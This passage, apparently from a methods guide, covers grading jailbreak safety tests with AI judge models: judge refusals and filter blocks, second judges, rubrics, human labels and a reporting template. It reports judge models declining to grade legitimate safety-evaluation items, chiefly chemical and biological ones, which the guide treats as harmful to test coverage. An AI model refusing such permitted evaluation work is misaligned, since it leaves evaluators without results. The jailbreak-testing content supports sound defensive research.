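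*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test whether models respond differently when part of a harmful request is in Chinese or Spanish. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-flash each graded the responses of four target models, none of them made by either company. The judges labelled refusal and unsafe content separately, and the researchers assigned no label when a verdict was missing or unreadable.

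For the two main target models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the judges agreed on at least 98% of both kinds of label. They still had different thresholds. Qwen flagged 301 of the 302 responses that Haiku labeled unsafe, plus 76 more, so its count was about 25% higher.

The difference was larger in a pilot, where switching from the primary judge to the second raised Gemini's unsafe rate from 6.4% to 17.4%. The main effect of language on unsafe responses changed much less, from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. Comparisons between conditions may therefore depend less on the choice of judge than absolute rates do.

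Both judges labelled 2,672 of Gemini's 2,675 non-empty responses and 2,691 of DeepSeek's 2,693. These counts don't cover an earlier check, made before the test, in which Haiku judged whether each translated prompt kept its original meaning. Haiku returned an empty reply for 117 of the 2,205 harmful prompts, and 105 of those came from chemical or biological requests.

Zhou and colleagues do not state the cause. The pattern fits a filter that reacts to the request, because ten requests received no verdict in any of their nine language versions. The researchers needed a verdict on every version of a request, so they had to exclude 14 of the 17 chemical and biological requests that had reached this check. Leaving missing verdicts blank avoids inventing data, but here it removed most of a subject that a safety test should cover.

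The second judge could not prevent this loss because it graded only the responses. Qwen might have managed the earlier check too, since it had already annotated the original requests without refusing any. Evaluators who want the benefit of two judges should therefore use both at every stage where a missing verdict can remove an item.

Zhou and colleagues also had two people label 185 responses without seeing the target's name or the judges' verdicts. Fifteen responses were unsafe according to the final human labels. Each judge found 14 of them, but Haiku also wrongly flagged six other responses and Qwen seven. This is good evidence that the judges did not often soften their verdicts in this test, but the sampled responses all came from prompts that had passed the earlier check.

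The second judge should also be a different model from the first. Biskupski and Kleber had each of six models review its own verdicts, and nearly every combination of model and prompt got worse. The F1 score fell by 0.01 for GPT-4o and by more for two small models.

### What a rubric can change

*K2-Horizon* describes a rubric meant to keep a judge from marking a refusal as harmful because the request was sensitive, or marking a harmful answer as safe because it opened with a disclaimer. In tasks where the target model should refuse, the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, must identify any harmful content in the response before comparing that content with the request.

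With the chemist's story, the judge would first identify the [ingredients] and [steps] in the text, then check whether they explain how to make [dangerous item]. If the target model had refused, the judge would in the first step find no harmful content, so the sensitive request should influence the verdict less.

The K2 Team writes that this order avoids both errors but reports no test of this claim. To show that the two steps reduce errors, the team would have needed to grade the same responses with and without them and compare both sets of verdicts with human labels. The idea is plausible, since an opening apology swayed most judges in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment. But Yang and colleagues found that judges could repeat an error that their prompt warned against.

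The team does not report how often Terra refused to grade, so the rubric's effect on refusals is also unknown. The prompt contains the request in either order, so a filter that reads the whole prompt can still react to it. The first step could cause more blocks if the judge writes out the dangerous content it finds. Having the judge name the type of content instead of restating it would at least avoid producing more harmful text.

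The K2 Team uses a different rubric for models that operate software. GPT-4o rates the help an attacker received from 0 (none) to 3 (substantial or complete), and the main safety figure is the share of attempts rated below 2. The team prefers this figure to the refusal rate because models word their refusals differently. A scale like this also separates incomplete help from complete instructions, which would have made the "partial" answers in *Systematic Evaluation* easier to interpret.

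An evaluator can legitimately describe the grading task more fully and accurately, which may reduce refusals by the judge model. Biskupski and Kleber saw these refusals cause formatting errors, especially under their most basic prompt. If the judge still refuses, the evaluator should send the item to a local judge or a person rather than disguise it and resubmit it to the same judge.

### People for the refused items

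An evaluator can have people grade the responses the judge refused to grade, which is affordable when there are only a few. At the price Souly and colleagues paid, one human label for each of the 34 such responses from Models A and B would cost about $60.

In a large test, people need to label only a random sample of the responses the judge refuses to grade. Suppose the judge refuses 600 of 4,000 responses, which puts the worst-case bounds on the score 15 points apart. If people label 100 of the 600 at random and find 70 harmful, then about 420 of the 600 are harmful. The uncertainty in that estimate could move the overall score by little more than one point in either direction. To compare target models, the evaluator needs a separate sample for each model.

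People should also label some of the responses that the judge did grade. Otherwise the score combines a human standard for the refused items with the judge's standard for the rest, with no measure of how much the two differ. Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute for these labels. Mu points out that six common evaluators define jailbreak success differently and that their developers validated them under different conditions.

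Correcting even a few labels can change a result. Menezes and colleagues used a program to detect refusals among their final model's responses to 218 harmful requests, and it flagged all but six as refusals. When the researchers read those six, they found that only one was harmful, which lowered the rate of harmful responses from 2.8% to 0.5%.

Human labels need to cover each subject, because high overall agreement can hide a high error rate in one of them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared the combined verdict of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 responses and found 89.0% agreement. Yet the evaluators missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cyber attacks, the subject where they missed the fewest. The researchers also had people relabel every response where the evaluators disagreed with the first human label. This corrects some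 human errors, but it doesn't catch cases where the person and the evaluators made the same mistake.

Labels will cost more for the most technical subjects, because a person without training may not know whether instructions for a pathogen would work, and an expert's time costs far more than $2 a response. Reading hundreds of descriptions of violence or abuse can also distress labellers, so they should know in advance what the work involves and be free to stop. They should not receive material that is illegal to possess.

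### Permission before the study

An evaluator may be able to get written permission through OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions or Anthropic's prior authorisation, although neither company mentions grading. No one seems to have published a test of whether permission reduces refusals or prevents suspensions, so the case for seeking it rests on common sense.

The provider's permission would probably protect the evaluator's account more than the data. The judge model's training would stay the same, and the provider might leave its filters on, so the evaluator would still have to count refusals. The provider would also learn about the test in advance, which is awkward if one of its own models is a target. A small team may wait a long time for an answer or never get one.

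An evaluator requesting permission could give the provider the details that Longpre and colleagues suggest for registering a study, plus the expected number of responses. The evaluator should also ask which subjects the provider excludes, how long it will keep the text, and whom to contact if the account is flagged. If the provider refuses permission for a subject, the evaluator can grade that part of the test locally or have people do it.

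### A reporting template

The template below reports the invented test of Models A and B. Square brackets mark details that the example does not supply.

| What to report | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | [Name, exact version, provider and grading dates]; no fallback in the main score | Same |
| Rubric and rule for a success | [Full text, and the date the evaluator fixed it] | Same |
| Responses sent to the judge | 200 | 200 |
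| Judge refusals | 30 (15%) | 4 (2%) |
| Refusals by subject | [Refusals and total responses for each subject] | [Same] |
| Refusals by source | [Written by the judge, or blocked by the provider] | [Same] |
| Other missing verdicts | 0 | 0 |
| How the score treats refusals | Leaves them out | Leaves them out |
| Attack success rate | 30 of 170 (17.6%) | 36 of 196 (18.4%) |
| Worst-case bounds | 15% to 30% | 18% to 20% |
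| Human labels on refused items | 30 harmful, 0 safe | 4 harmful, 0 safe |
| Second judge's agreement with those labels | 60% | 60% |
| First judge's agreement with human labels on graded items | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success rate with human labels for refused items | 30% | 20% |

The first judge gave no verdict on the items it refused, so only a substitute judge's verdicts can be compared with the human labels on those items. The 60% is the second judge's assumed accuracy from the earlier example. An evaluator without human labels should keep these rows and write "not checked" in them.

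The grading dates matter because a judge model's name may not identify its exact version. Zhou and colleagues had this problem with their two main target models. They received no version identifier from Google or DeepSeek, and they tie their results to the day they ran the test.

Evaluators can let others recalculate the score without publishing dangerous text. *The Missing Compliance Class* releases the item identifiers, the labels, every judge's individual votes and the rubrics, but restricts access to the responses.
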